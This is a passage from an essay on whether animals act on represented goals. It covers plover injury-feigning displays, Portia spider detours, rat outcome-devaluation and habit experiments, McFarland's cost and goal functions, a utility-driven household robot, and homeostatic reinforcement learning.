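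Judging by the sentence they quote, "slayer" is also too strong a word for him, because he wrote only that the field had not yet produced a refutable theory.

Bekoff and Allen reply to McFarland's treatment of the literature but not to his main reason for doubting goals, that an animal controlled by one would trade off its needs badly. Allen had come closer to addressing this in his dissertation, *Attributing Intentional States to Animals*, where he argued that natural selection operates on the intentional properties of organisms, so a full evolutionary explanation has to mention them. If Allen is right, McFarland could not use natural selection to dismiss all such properties. But selection could favor a monkey's alarm call because the call is reliably about leopards, even if the caller does not represent anything the call will achieve.

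### Plovers that feign injury

Ristau had also replied to Dennett's 1983 paper, in *Intentional plovers or just dumb birds?* She recalls that her interest began when Dennett said at a workshop that birds feigning injury were only performing innate responses.

Piping plovers are small, sand-colored birds that nest on the ground, often on beaches. When an intruder comes near the eggs or chicks, a parent may struggle along the sand, dragging one or both wings and calling raucously. To a human observer, it looks and sounds injured. Many scientists took this broken-wing display to be a fixed action pattern, an inborn sequence of movements that a stimulus sets off. Others took it for a convulsion caused by conflicting drives to flee and to attack. They expected the bird to begin when it first noticed the intruder and to move in a random direction.

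Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology: Past, Present and Speculations on the Future*, instead looked for behavior she would expect if the bird were trying to lead the intruder away. The bird should usually move in a suitable direction as it displays. It should also watch the intruder and change its behavior if the intruder does not follow.

She tested this on a barrier island off Virginia, using people as intruders because encounters with real predators are rare and her remote-controlled stuffed raccoon had trouble on the beach. The intruder walked near the eggs or chicks and sometimes followed the displaying bird. The intruder and a second observer kept in touch by walkie-talkie and recorded what happened on audiotape. The second observer also filmed it.

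The plovers usually moved to a new position before they displayed. In all 13 cases in which a bird flew to that position, it landed closer to the intruder than it had been, and in 11 of them it also landed closer to the center of her field of view. A bird that was trying to escape would have flown the other way. Ristau's 1993 article reports that in 44 of 45 cases the bird displayed in front of the intruder. She has since given the same count for displays that would have led a follower farther from the eggs or chicks, so it is unclear whether both measures gave that result. In both accounts, however, nearly all the displays led away from the eggs or chicks. Photographs and videos also show birds looking back over their shoulders at the intruder while displaying.

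Ristau then compared what the birds did when the intruder followed with what they did when she did not:

| Bird's next move | Intruder did not follow (31 cases) | Intruder followed (5 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped displaying and came back toward her | 17 | 0 |
| Continued or displayed more intensely | 9 | not reported separately |
| Flew to its chicks or elsewhere, or unclear | 5 | not reported separately |

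If following made no difference and the cases were independent, there would be about a 3% chance that the bird failed to come back in all five cases where the intruder followed. This is suggestive, but five cases are very few, and some may have come from the same bird. The difference also has a simpler explanation. An intruder who follows the bird stays close to it, while one who doesn't is soon left behind. A plover that moved closer whenever the intruder was too far away would produce the same pattern.

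In one series of experiments, the birds displayed in only 40% of direct approaches to the nest, and often kept low and silent instead. Ristau also mentions the killdeer, a related plover, which treats cows differently from predators. A cow does not eat eggs but may step on them. The killdeer stays put until the cow is close, then flies up at its face, which makes the cow turn aside.

In Audubon's *Injury or Illusion*, the ornithologist Léna de Framond, lead author of a survey of the display across bird species, says it is instinctive rather than learned. This doesn't contradict Ristau, who accepts that the display evolved and asks how the bird uses it. Similarly, babies are born able to cry, but an older child may cry to get something.

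### The plover's costs

On a goal account, the plover represents a state in which the intruder is away from the nest, and does what it expects to bring that state about. This account predicts all of Ristau's main results. The bird should get the intruder's attention, lead her away from the eggs, check whether she is following and try again if she is not.

A cost function can predict them as well. Suppose the eggs are worth 4 units to the plover, and an intruder walking toward the nest has a 40% chance of finding them. A display in front of her reduces that chance to 10%, which saves 1.2 units on average. The display costs the bird 0.5 units in energy and danger, so the bird should display. If she is walking past at a distance and has only a 10% chance of finding the eggs, even a perfect display would save just 0.4 units, so the bird should stay hidden. A display saves nothing if she doesn't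 see it or ignores it. The bird should therefore move into her view before displaying, and stop and reposition itself if she ignores the display and walks on.

Natural selection could have given the plover built-in responses to where the intruder is, which way she is heading and whether she is following, so the bird would not have to do these sums. It would need information about its present situation, including where its eggs are, but it would not have to represent the intruder's eventual departure.

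An experimenter could separate the two accounts by changing what the display achieves. The intruder might walk toward the nest whenever the bird displayed, and walk away whenever it sat still. A bird with a represented goal and some ability to learn should stop displaying and sit still, while one with only inborn responses should keep displaying even though this brings the intruder closer to the nest. A switch to sitting still would not be conclusive, because a bird could also learn gradually that sitting still works without representing why.

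Ristau's other experiments show that plovers do learn. Two people in different clothes walked past a nest at the same distance. One then walked up to the nest and hovered over it, usually about twice. When both walked past again, the plovers were more agitated by the one who had come close. The plovers therefore don't have one fixed response to all people. Ristau grants that this might be conditioned fear, and that nobody knows whether the birds have a concept of danger. On the cost account, the plover has simply learned to treat one person as a greater risk.

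In another experiment, plovers left their nests for longer when a person 15 to 25 meters from the dunes faced the nest than when she faced the sea. Ristau takes this as a sign that the birds may be sensitive to what an intruder is attending to. But the person's whole body faced the same way as her eyes, so the birds might have responded to seeing her front instead of her back.

One observation comes closer to showing a represented goal. Ristau played recorded distress calls of chicks to parent plovers through a speaker. One parent searched from the air above the speaker for more than 15 minutes, then abruptly flew to search another spot, where a speaker had stood in an experiment a few days earlier. The bird must have remembered the place in some form. It was plausibly looking for a chick, but the distress call might instead have set off a search that shifted to any place where the bird had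 heard such calls before, and a single observation of one bird is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ristau concludes only that the plover wants to lead the intruder away, and she places this desire somewhere on a continuum between reflex and human planning. She is puzzled by the idea that the bird might also want the intruder to *believe* that its wing is broken, because when the display fails, the bird walks normally or flies back to the intruder, which an injured bird could not do.

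According to *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature* (Veit, 2025), Ristau also argues that wanting would help plovers manage the complicated decisions they face at different stages of life. McFarland started from the same complexity but concluded that goals would get in the way. The usefulness of wanting cannot settle which of them is right about plovers, because a bird with well-adjusted responses could manage many of the same decisions without wanting anything.

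### *Portia*'s detours

The spider *Portia* makes long detours to reach its prey, and Barrett explains these detours with a rule about horizontal lines. In experiments published in 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let spiders look from a raised perch at prey and at two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, a spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey. The spiders tended to take the route that led to the prey, even when they first had to move away from it.

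Tarsitano and Richard Andrew then studied where *Portia* looks before it sets out. In their 1999 experiments, one route sometimes had a gap. The spiders seemed to move their gaze outward from the prey along horizontal features and to turn back where a feature ended. A gap therefore kept them from visually tracing the broken route, and they came to look more at the complete one. A spider that then headed for the part it had looked at most would usually choose correctly, without comparing the two whole routes or imagining itself at the end of either.

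In 2016, Fiona Cross and Jackson published a harder test with 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. From the top of a tower surrounded by water, each spider could see two boxes, one containing prey. It then had to come down and choose between two walkways while the prey was out of view. Sometimes it reached the wrong walkway first and had to pass it to get to the correct one. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one, and Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders were using representations.

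The rule about horizontal lines can explain how a spider on the tower picks a route, but the spider must still retain that choice when it climbs down to the walkways. A stored direction would often be enough for this, even if the spider had no representation of the prey, just as a driver can follow the instruction "take the second left" without knowing what is there.

Cross and Jackson's 2017 work on counting makes it more likely that *Portia* remembers the prey itself. They showed spiders a certain number of prey and sometimes changed the number while the spiders were on a detour and could not see the prey. Spiders that found two prey where there had been one, or one where there had been two, behaved differently from spiders that found the same number as before. The spiders must have kept some information about the prey during the detour. The experiment does not show whether they used it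 to find their way, because a spider could steer by a stored direction and compare the prey with its memory only on arrival.

### What flexible behavior rules out

If an animal has only a fixed response, the same stimulus should always set off the same movements, so one well-documented exception is enough to refute the fixed-response explanation. Ristau observed several exceptions in plovers, which sometimes displayed and sometimes hid, and usually moved to a new position before displaying.

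Refuting a cost function is much harder, because it can depend on so many things at once. Suppose a plover's choice depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the intruder is close, heading for the nest, looking toward the bird and known to be dangerous. These facts combine into 16 situations. If the bird can hide, display, come closer or leave, there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign one activity to each situation. As long as the bird always does the same thing in the same situation, one of these assignments will match its behavior exactly. Even a researcher who varied all four facts with perfect control could therefore not rule out every cost function.

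To meet Bennett's test, Ristau needs to find new situations in which "the plover wants the intruder away from its nest" correctly predicts the bird's behavior, but the cost account needs another input or weight for each one. Her experiments with the broken-wing display mostly varied things that a nesting plover's ancestors would have met many times, such as where an intruder was and whether it followed. Natural selection could therefore have shaped the birds' responses to them.

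## Testing whether an animal acts on a represented outcome

Experimental psychologists test whether a represented outcome guides an animal's action by changing the outcome and watching whether the animal adjusts. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that delivers sugar pellets. Its ancestors never encountered such a lever, so natural selection cannot have given it a built-in response to one. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenter can change what pressing delivers, or how much the rat likes the pellets, and see whether the rat's behavior changes.

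### Two criteria and an objection

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a standard for such experiments in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). *GOALIATH*, a later paper on a theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes this standard as a desire criterion and a belief criterion. The desire criterion requires the rat's pressing to depend on how much it values the pellets now, and the belief criterion requires the pressing to depend on the rat's knowledge that pressing causes pellets to arrive.

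The rat has to meet both the belief criterion and the desire criterion. If it stopped pressing once it disliked the pellets, but kept pressing when pellets came just as often without any pressing, it would meet only the desire criterion. The belief and the desire must also interact "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal", according to Dickinson's 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy lecture notes. This definition is very close to the strict sense of "goal-directed".

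Allen and Bekoff objected in 1995 that the standard was too strict. Heyes and Dickinson's reply, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), restates their main points. Allen and Bekoff argued that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, because a scientist can always keep attributing the belief by changing some other assumption. They also argued that the criteria take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings, and that a belief or desire can cause behavior that makes no sense as a means to anything. For example, a student's strong desire to pass an exam may cause him to bite his nails, but the biting would fail any test of whether he does it in order to pass.

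Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, gives a more general reason for not fixing a standard too early. Before chemists understood atoms, they identified gold by its color, density and hardness. Defining gold by those properties would have settled in advance a question they could answer only by comparing many samples. He thinks researchers should likewise start with a rough idea of which states are about something and revise it as they compare species.

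Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single experiment is decisive, and gave an example from Dickinson's own work. Thirst changes how hungry rats work for a sugar solution if they have already consumed it while thirsty. A researcher who expected thirst to change the solution's appeal, but tested rats without that experience, might see no change and wrongly conclude that they have no desire for it. But Heyes and Dickinson also thought that people explain behavior by beliefs and desires much too easily, since they can explain even a sunflower's turning toward the sun that way. Such an explanation is of very little use if no result would make a researcher give it up.

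They also asked how anyone could recognize a belief or desire that causes only irrational behavior. We know the student wants to pass because he also studies, which makes sense as a means of passing. If an animal only ever did the equivalent of biting its nails, we would have no reason to credit it with such a desire.

Part of the dispute was about *omission schedules*, in which an action cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. In one experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although approaching was the wrong way to reach it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might reasonably believe that approaching worked, since they still got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus after learning that it signaled food. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. It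 gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, and it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, the trials in which it got food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, they led to more pecking. The simpler explanation is that pigeons peck at whatever signals food, so the pecking returns whenever the stimulus becomes a reliable signal again. A bird that was checking whether pecking had begun to work would peck a few times and stop.

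Heyes and Dickinson were right that a test has to depart from the situations in which an animal evolved. In those situations, natural selection can make behavior look rational whatever goes on inside the animal, which was the problem with the plovers' displays. But Allen and Bekoff's objection still limits what we can conclude when an animal fails the test. The pigeon's record shows that one kind of pecking doesn't depend on its consequences, though the same bird may well act on represented outcomes when it does something else. The criteria are therefore better for classifying actions than for classifying animals.

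### Making a food unattractive

In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter makes an outcome unattractive after an animal has learned an action that produces it, and then tests the action without delivering the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments of this kind with hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type of food for free, regardless of what they did. In the first experiment they got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated within each session.
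2. The experimenters gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods, by making them ill after they had eaten it. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.
4. In a final test, pressing produced food once more.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less in step 3 than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups were hungry, had learned to press for food, and had been through the illness, so a general effect such as feeling weak or disliking the place should have reduced pressing equally in the two groups. The aversions were about equally strong in the final test.

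The lever produces no pellets in step 3. If it did, a rat could press, taste a pellet that it now found disgusting, and press less often afterward. Any animal that learns from reward and punishment could do that without representing the pellet beforehand. Without pellets, pressing has the same result for both groups. The rats in the experimental group can then press less than the other group only by combining what they learned at the lever, that pressing brings this food, with what they learned while eating, that this food is bad.

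Any rat gradually presses less when it gets nothing for pressing, so pressing would drop from training to test in every group. The experimenters therefore have to compare the groups with each other.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning provides two models of what the rats might be doing. A *model-free* learner chooses actions by their stored values, which it updates after acting. A *model-based* learner predicts the outcome of each action and evaluates that outcome. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* describes the model-based learner as combining a record of which state follows which action with a record of how rewarding the end states are.

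Suppose half of a rat's presses produce a pellet, and that a pellet is worth 2 units to a hungry rat. Pressing is then worth 1.0 on average, and after enough training both kinds of learner value it at about 1.0. Now suppose illness reduces the worth of a pellet to 0 while the lever is out of reach:

| | After training | After devaluation, before any further press |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of pressing (model-free) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
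| Chance of a pellet × current worth of a pellet (model-based) | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

The model-free rat has stored only the number 1.0, which contains no information about pellets. That number has not changed, because the rat has not pressed since the pellets lost their worth. If each unrewarded press lowers the stored value by a tenth, the value falls to 0.9, then to 0.81, and is below half its original level after seven presses. The value would fall in the same way for a rat whose free food became disgusting. A purely model-free account therefore predicts no difference between Adams and Dickinson's groups, but they found one.

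The two factors in the model-based calculation, the chance of a pellet and its worth, match Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, draw the same distinction between belief-like representations of which states are most probable and desire-like representations of which are most valuable.

A negative number could also represent the outcome's worth. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an agent that must press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a reward of 1, and it assigns poisoned food a reward of −1. Under this calculation, pressing the lever becomes something to avoid.

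Researchers often equate model-based choice with goals and model-free choice with habits. *Binary Theorizing* objects that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact, and that people disagree about what the terms imply. The arithmetic shows only that one kind of stored value cannot produce Adams and Dickinson's result. It doesn't show how the rat's brain combines what the rat knows.

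### Hunger and the worth of food

A cost account can explain changes in the rat's behavior that a fixed stored value cannot, because its costs depend on the rat's internal state. Suppose the rat follows the pigeon's rule. If the weight and speed are both 1 and the rat has 10 units of hunger, the index for pressing is 10. After a large meal, its hunger falls to 1 unit and the index falls to 1. The rule therefore predicts that a full rat will press much less, even if it has no representation of pellets. Devaluing food only by feeding the rat until it is full therefore cannot show whether the rat acts on a cost function or a represented outcome.

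In 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were not hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets in that state. Dickinson and Dawson had found a similar effect in the late 1980s when they switched rats from hunger to thirst. The rats' behavior changed only if they had already had a chance to consume sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty.

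A rat learns what a food is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state, a process Balleine and Dickinson called *incentive learning*. Even illness may not be enough by itself to stop a rat from working for a food. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats that had become ill after working for a sugar solution kept working for it unless they had tasted it again before the test.

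The model-based calculation can accommodate this if the rat uses the worth it last learned for the pellets. A rat that has eaten pellets only when hungry still treats them as worth 2 units when it is full, so it values pressing the lever at 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If it then eats a few while full and learns that they are worth only 0.2, the value of pressing falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, even though the rat has not pressed the lever in between.

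These experiments create a problem for a cost account in which hunger drives pressing directly, because such a rat would slow down as soon as it was full. McFarland could correctly describe the result by saying that the rat's goal function has fallen behind its real costs, as the pigeon's did when it moved to a drier place. But the pigeon's descendants take many generations to correct their weights, whereas the rat corrects its error by eating some pellets. The rat revises the value of a particular food, and the new value then affects its pressing, even though it was not pressing when it ate the pellets.

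### Two foods and two actions

The effect of devaluing one of two foods is harder for the cost account to explain. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, each of which produced a different food. They then devalued one food and let the rats choose between the actions, neither of which now produced food. The rats performed the action that had produced the devalued food less than the other action.

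Suppose half the rats have learned that the lever brings pellets and the chain brings sugar solution, and the other half have learned the reverse. The same illness then makes all of them averse to pellets. All the rats are equally hungry and are in the same box with the same lever and chain, but the first half should now avoid the lever and the second half should avoid the chain. A cost function that depends only on hunger, the activity and the surroundings gives every rat the same costs, so it cannot predict this difference.

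A defender of the cost account could make the function more detailed by giving the rat one internal variable for pellets and another for sugar. Shizgal and Conover's work suggests that an animal's needs adjust the value of each taste separately. Illness would then raise the cost of eating pellets without changing the cost of drinking sugar solution. This seems right for eating, but to apply the cost of pellets to pressing a lever, the rat also needs some internal link between pressing and pellets in particular.

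Natural selection can build the link between drinking and relief from thirst into a pigeon, because drinking has always reduced thirst. Nothing in a rat's ancestry links levers to pellets, and the experimenter can reverse the pairing for the next rat. The rat also could not have learned the right value for pressing from experience, because it pressed only while pellets were good and has not pressed since they became bad. If ten foods could each be good or bad, a rat that relied on stored action values would have to try its actions again under each of 1,024 combinations. A rat that remembers which food each action brings needs only one memory for each action and a current value for each food.

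A rat might still pass this test without knowing that its action causes the food. The sight of the lever might remind it of pellets it now finds disgusting, and that memory might keep it away. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 by training rats to push a single hanging pole in one direction for one food and in the other direction for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole looked the same whichever way a rat was about to push, so the sight of it could not explain the choice.

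### Overtraining and habits

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that whether rats pass this test depends on how much training they have had. After moderate training, devaluing the food reduced lever pressing, but after extensive training the rats pressed about as much as if the food were still good. Many psychologists concluded that practice turns a goal-directed action into a *habit*, in which a stimulus such as the lever triggers the action directly.

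*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* treats the choice between the two kinds of control as a compromise. Predicting an outcome takes time but is accurate when circumstances change, while using a stored value is quick and usually good enough in a familiar task. The robot that inspected corridors faced the same problem, because it saved power by reconsidering its goals less often. If rats work this way, a trade-off of costs determines when they consult a represented outcome. McFarland's view of selection would then explain why animals have goals for some actions, although he used it to argue that they mostly act without goals.

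In 1985, Dickinson attributed the habits of overtrained rats to their steady rate of pressing rather than to the amount of training itself. A rat that presses at a steady rate no longer finds out what happens when it presses more or less. Some reward schedules have the same effect from the start. If one pellet becomes available each minute and the next press collects it, the rat gets about one pellet a minute whether it presses 20 or 40 times a minute. If every tenth press produces a pellet, the same doubling of its rate doubles the pellets from 2 to 4. Dickinson reported that even limited training favors habits when reward depends as loosely on pressing as it does in the first schedule.

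A later experiment with children fits his explanation. Klossek and colleagues (2011) rewarded actions with video clips and made sure that two groups performed the actions equally often. During training, one group could choose between two actions, while the other had only one available at a time. The children then watched one of the clips until they were tired of it. Afterward, the group that had been able to choose preferred the action that produced the other clip, while the other group chose both actions equally often.

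*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed a lever for alcohol and received it for about one press in three. Before each test, the rats could drink either alcohol, to devalue it, or sugar solution. Drinking alcohol first made them press less, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. The result was much the same when water replaced the sugar solution. On this schedule, a rat that presses more always gets more alcohol, so Dickinson would expect a habit to develop slowly. With training, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

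Even when overtrained rats fail the test, the cause may not be habit. In one series of experiments, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry, ate some pellets when they were not hungry, and then took the test in that state. Overtrained rats did not press less. This was because they had eaten so many pellets while hungry during training, not because they had pressed so many times. After all those pellets, eating a few when they were not hungry did not change how much they valued them. When the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more pellets in that state, the rats did press less, which showed that they had kept the link between pressing and pellets.

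*Hierarchical Action Control* warns that showing an action to be a habit is not straightforward. Researchers usually infer a habit when devaluing the food does not change the animal's behavior, but that result can have many other causes. The animal may not have learned that the food has changed, it may not care enough about the change, or the experiment may include too few animals to detect a difference.

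The evidence is weaker in people than in rats. In an influential experiment, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press one key for M&M's and another for Fritos. One group had a single training session, and the other had six sessions over three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward they could press the keys again, but they received no food. The group with more training responded more habitually.

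Several research groups have since failed to reproduce this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, including two attempts to repeat the study with snacks, and found no sign that extensive training made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although people said their responses had become more automatic. The second paper suggests that habits may take weeks or months to grow measurably stronger, and notes that experimenters have not always reproduced the overtraining effect in rats.

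A more recent replication, *The evaluation of devaluation*, used money instead of snacks, because experimenters cannot make people eat as much as the procedure requires and people may be embarrassed to overeat in a laboratory. Longer training made no difference with money either.

The failed replications have two proposed explanations. Gera and colleagues and Pool and colleagues proposed that most participants were already as habitual as they could get after very little training, so more training had no further effect. *The evaluation of devaluation* instead attributes the failures to the procedure. If someone still likes M&M's somewhat after eating a bowl of them, they may press the key for M&M's because they want more, and the researcher will mistake this goal-directed action for a habit.

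The first explanation would give McFarland's claim some support, because it would mean that people act without reference to outcomes after only brief practice. If the second is correct, researchers have been counting goal-directed actions as habits. We therefore can't safely infer that animals do most things by habit from the fact that they do most things repeatedly.

### What passing the test shows

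A rat that passes the test with two actions and two foods has information about which food each action brings, and uses it together with each food's current value. The rat therefore has an explicit goal representation in the ordinary strict sense. McFarland's own conditions for explicitness are harder to assess, because the test does not identify what physically carries the information in the brain. But the test does suggest that the information is more than part of a procedure for pressing, since the rat learns that pellets are bad while eating them and uses this when deciding whether to press.

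The devaluation test mainly concerns the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion directly, an experimenter can change whether the action causes the outcome. Suppose that in each second a rat has a 5% chance of receiving a pellet if it presses a lever and no chance if it doesn't. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that the chance is 5% either way. The pellets are worth as much as before, but pressing no longer makes one more likely, and a rat that knows this should press less. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in the outcome's value and to changes in whether the action causes the outcome.

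A rat can pass these tests without being conscious of the pellets or planning several steps ahead. Passing also doesn't show that the rat keeps representing the outcome until it gets there. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* requires a goal-directed agent to use representations of desired outcomes both to select its behavior and to regulate it. A rat could think of pellets when it chose the lever and then press without thinking of them again. Devaluation would reveal that it selected the action by its outcome, but showing that it also used the outcome to regulate the action would require a test of how it corrects itself along the way.

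The experiments refute one step in McFarland's argument, the claim that an animal could behave as real animals do without representing any end state. A rat without such a representation could not choose between a lever and a chain as real rats do, unless its cost function included a learned link from each action to its particular food. A represented outcome is then the simpler explanation, as it was for the robot that could reach its dock from any room.

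The experiments do not affect his argument about trade-offs, because a rat can weigh a represented pellet against rest or safety, much as the robot with two goals weighed its end states.

It is less clear how much this evidence weakens the claim that *few* animals are goal-directed. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, researchers have found goal-directed action in a variety of species, including humans, so rats are not the only example. But each experiment covers only one or two learned actions in a laboratory, and most animal species have never been tested this way. An animal might also use represented outcomes for a few recently learned actions and do everything else without them.

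These experiments barely apply to the pigeon drinking at the pond, because the bird did not have to learn that drinking relieves thirst. An experimenter could teach the pigeon two new actions, each producing a different liquid, and then make one liquid unpleasant. If the bird switched to the action that produced the other liquid, it would have represented the outcomes of those actions, but it might still drink from the pond without representing the state of having had enough.

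## From designed robot costs to trained rewards

Psychologists have to infer from a rat's choices whether it represents the food it is working for, whereas an engineer knows what her robot represents because she decided what to store in it. McFarland and Bösser describe such a design, for a robot that cleans a house, in their tenth chapter, "the goal function in robot architecture".

The robot has four activities, according to St Johnston's review of the book in Times Higher Education: recharging its battery, washing and putting away the dishes, cleaning the floors and cleaning the windows. Each has its own utility function. The book explains how to combine these into one goal function and how to tell whether the combination will lead to stable behavior. The robot keeps reassessing whether another activity has become more worthwhile than its current one, rather than following a timetable.

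Suppose the robot follows the pigeon's rule. Every chore drains the battery, so the robot has to subtract the value of that power from the chore's index:

| Activity | Weight × speed × deficit | Power used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Dishes | 2 × 3 × 12 = 72 | 10 | 62 |
| Floors | 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 | 10 | 38 |
| Windows | 1 × 1 × 9 = 9 | 10 | −1 |

The robot washes the dishes. Cleaning the windows would currently make things worse, because the power it would use is worth more than cleaner glass. If each chore uses one unit of power an hour, washing and recharging become equally valuable, at about 50, after about half an hour. The robot then leaves for its dock, even though nobody has given it a rule to recharge at a certain battery level.

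Robots with represented goals also need a way to coordinate them. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that an agent with several aims may undermine one while pursuing another, as when a person wants both food and social status. He thinks agents need mechanisms to prevent this, and need them more as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex. A goal function could be such a mechanism for a robot that stored "clean floors" and "full battery" as goals.

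### Whose goal is a clean house?

In *On representation, goals and cognition*, Lanz and McFarland distinguish the views of designer, observer and agent. Here, the designer wants a clean house, or at least a robot that people will buy. An observer who sees the robot leave the sink might say that it wants to be fully charged before dinner. The robot, as the agent, stores four deficits with their weights and speeds. Its count of dirty dishes is a representation on their account, because the goal function uses it, but nothing in the robot represents a clean house.

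The computer scientist Clancey similarly asks who owns the representations in robot programs, and whether the knowledge is in the designer's specification, the robot's memory, the robot's relation to its surroundings or what observers say about it. For this robot, the answer differs by item. The clean house appears in the designer's specification, and the number of dirty plates is in the robot's memory. The fact that washing plates helps make a house clean depends on how the robot's skills fit the house, and is in neither the weights nor the count.

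### What the design left out

St Johnston objected that the design assumes the robot can already do the difficult parts. To decide whether to wash up, the robot has to count dirty plates. In 1995, computer vision could not reliably tell plates from other objects in a real kitchen, let alone dirty plates from clean ones. Even to recharge, the robot has to find its way back to the dock. He would have found the design more convincing if the robot could take into account the cost of getting lost or of trying to wash paper plates.

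For example, if three of the 12 plates are paper, the dishes are worth only 54 before the cost of power, and the robot should leave for its dock after about six minutes. It stays for half an hour because its count is wrong, even though its weights are correct.

St Johnston's more serious objection is about the number of skills a robot needs. Each skill has to be very simple, so the robot needs a great many of them to do anything complex. If each of four activities requires 20 skills, the robot has 80 candidates instead of four. But McFarland and Bösser acknowledge that it can compare only a few candidates at a time. They propose a review procedure to narrow them down, and St Johnston complains that they never explain how it could work. He is also unimpressed by their comparison of evolution to the design of robots for a competitive market, and notes that no real robot's behavior supports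 the theory.

Later robotics has answered some of this. Household vacuum cleaners now find their own way back to their docks. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Recognizing a plate is the same kind of problem. Robots that choose by utility also exist. *The utility function method for behaviour selection in autonomous robots* (2010) belongs to a tradition in which engineers give a robot a set of basic behaviors and a process that turns them on and off according to the robot's state. Engineers have applied utility-based selection to wheeled robots, sometimes using simulated evolution to set the utility functions. McFarland later worked on a smaller problem with Spier in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), which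 studied robots that alternate between work and refueling.

None of this supplies the missing review procedure, but machine learning can greatly reduce the computation each comparison takes. Butlin's other main example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each screen, it estimates the long-run value of each joystick action and picks the highest. Training has already adjusted these estimates to reflect the actions' consequences, so DQN does not have to work them out during the game. It still chooses from a short list of moves, so St Johnston's objection still applies, but with less force.

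### Training in place of natural selection

DQN's designers did not write its values into it. They chose a reward function, in this case the game score, and a learning algorithm produced the policy. McFarland's distinction between the cost function and the goal function carries over fairly well:

| | Pigeon | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process that shapes the agent | natural selection | training |
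| Standard for success | cost function | training objective |
| What the agent chooses by | goal function | whatever values it has acquired |

Butlin compares natural selection, which acts on a population, with learning, which acts on a single system. In natural selection, traits spread or disappear depending on how many offspring their bearers leave. In learning, dispositions or connection strengths persist or change depending on the feedback they bring. In both cases, a feature can be there because of its past effects.

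The comparison also explains how an agent's values can differ from the standard that shaped them. The pigeon that moved to a drier place kept its old weights and drank too little. Likewise, a robot that learned to clean where electricity was cheap would use too much where it was expensive, until somebody retrained it.

Animals complicate the comparison because they also learn during their lives, from reward signals that their brains generate. Natural selection shapes those signals, which then influence what the animal comes to value. An engineer's reward function therefore resembles both the cost function, because it sets a standard, and the animal's reward signals, because it teaches the agent.

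### Reward as a fall in cost

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected these inner signals to bodily needs in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and its ideal state. To calculate it, they raise each deficit to a power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

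With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the same as the pigeon's cost per minute with equal weights. At a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 6, it is 10² + 6² = 136. Half a minute of drinking reduces thirst to 5, and half a minute of feeding reduces hunger to 9.5, so the rewards are

drinking: 136 − (10² + 5²) = 11

feeding: 136 − (9.5² + 6²) = 9.75

Drinking earns more, and the pigeon's rule also has it drink first.

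Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with n > m > 1, which make one need reduce the reward for satisfying another. If n is 3 and m is 2, reducing thirst from 6 to 5 gives a reward of about 3.5 to a bird that isn't hungry, but only 1.3 to one with a hunger of 10. Half a minute of feeding gives the hungry bird 2.1, so it should eat first. The general theory therefore doesn't determine which activity comes first, because that depends on the shape of the drive function, which experimenters have to discover.

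Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that collects the most reward also keeps the drive lowest over time, provided that the agent discounts future rewards. The proof fails without discounting, because the rewards are the steps down from 136 to zero and so add up to 136 on every route from (10, 6) to full satisfaction. The balanced path and the thirst-first path would earn the same total reward, even though their total costs were 586 and 669.

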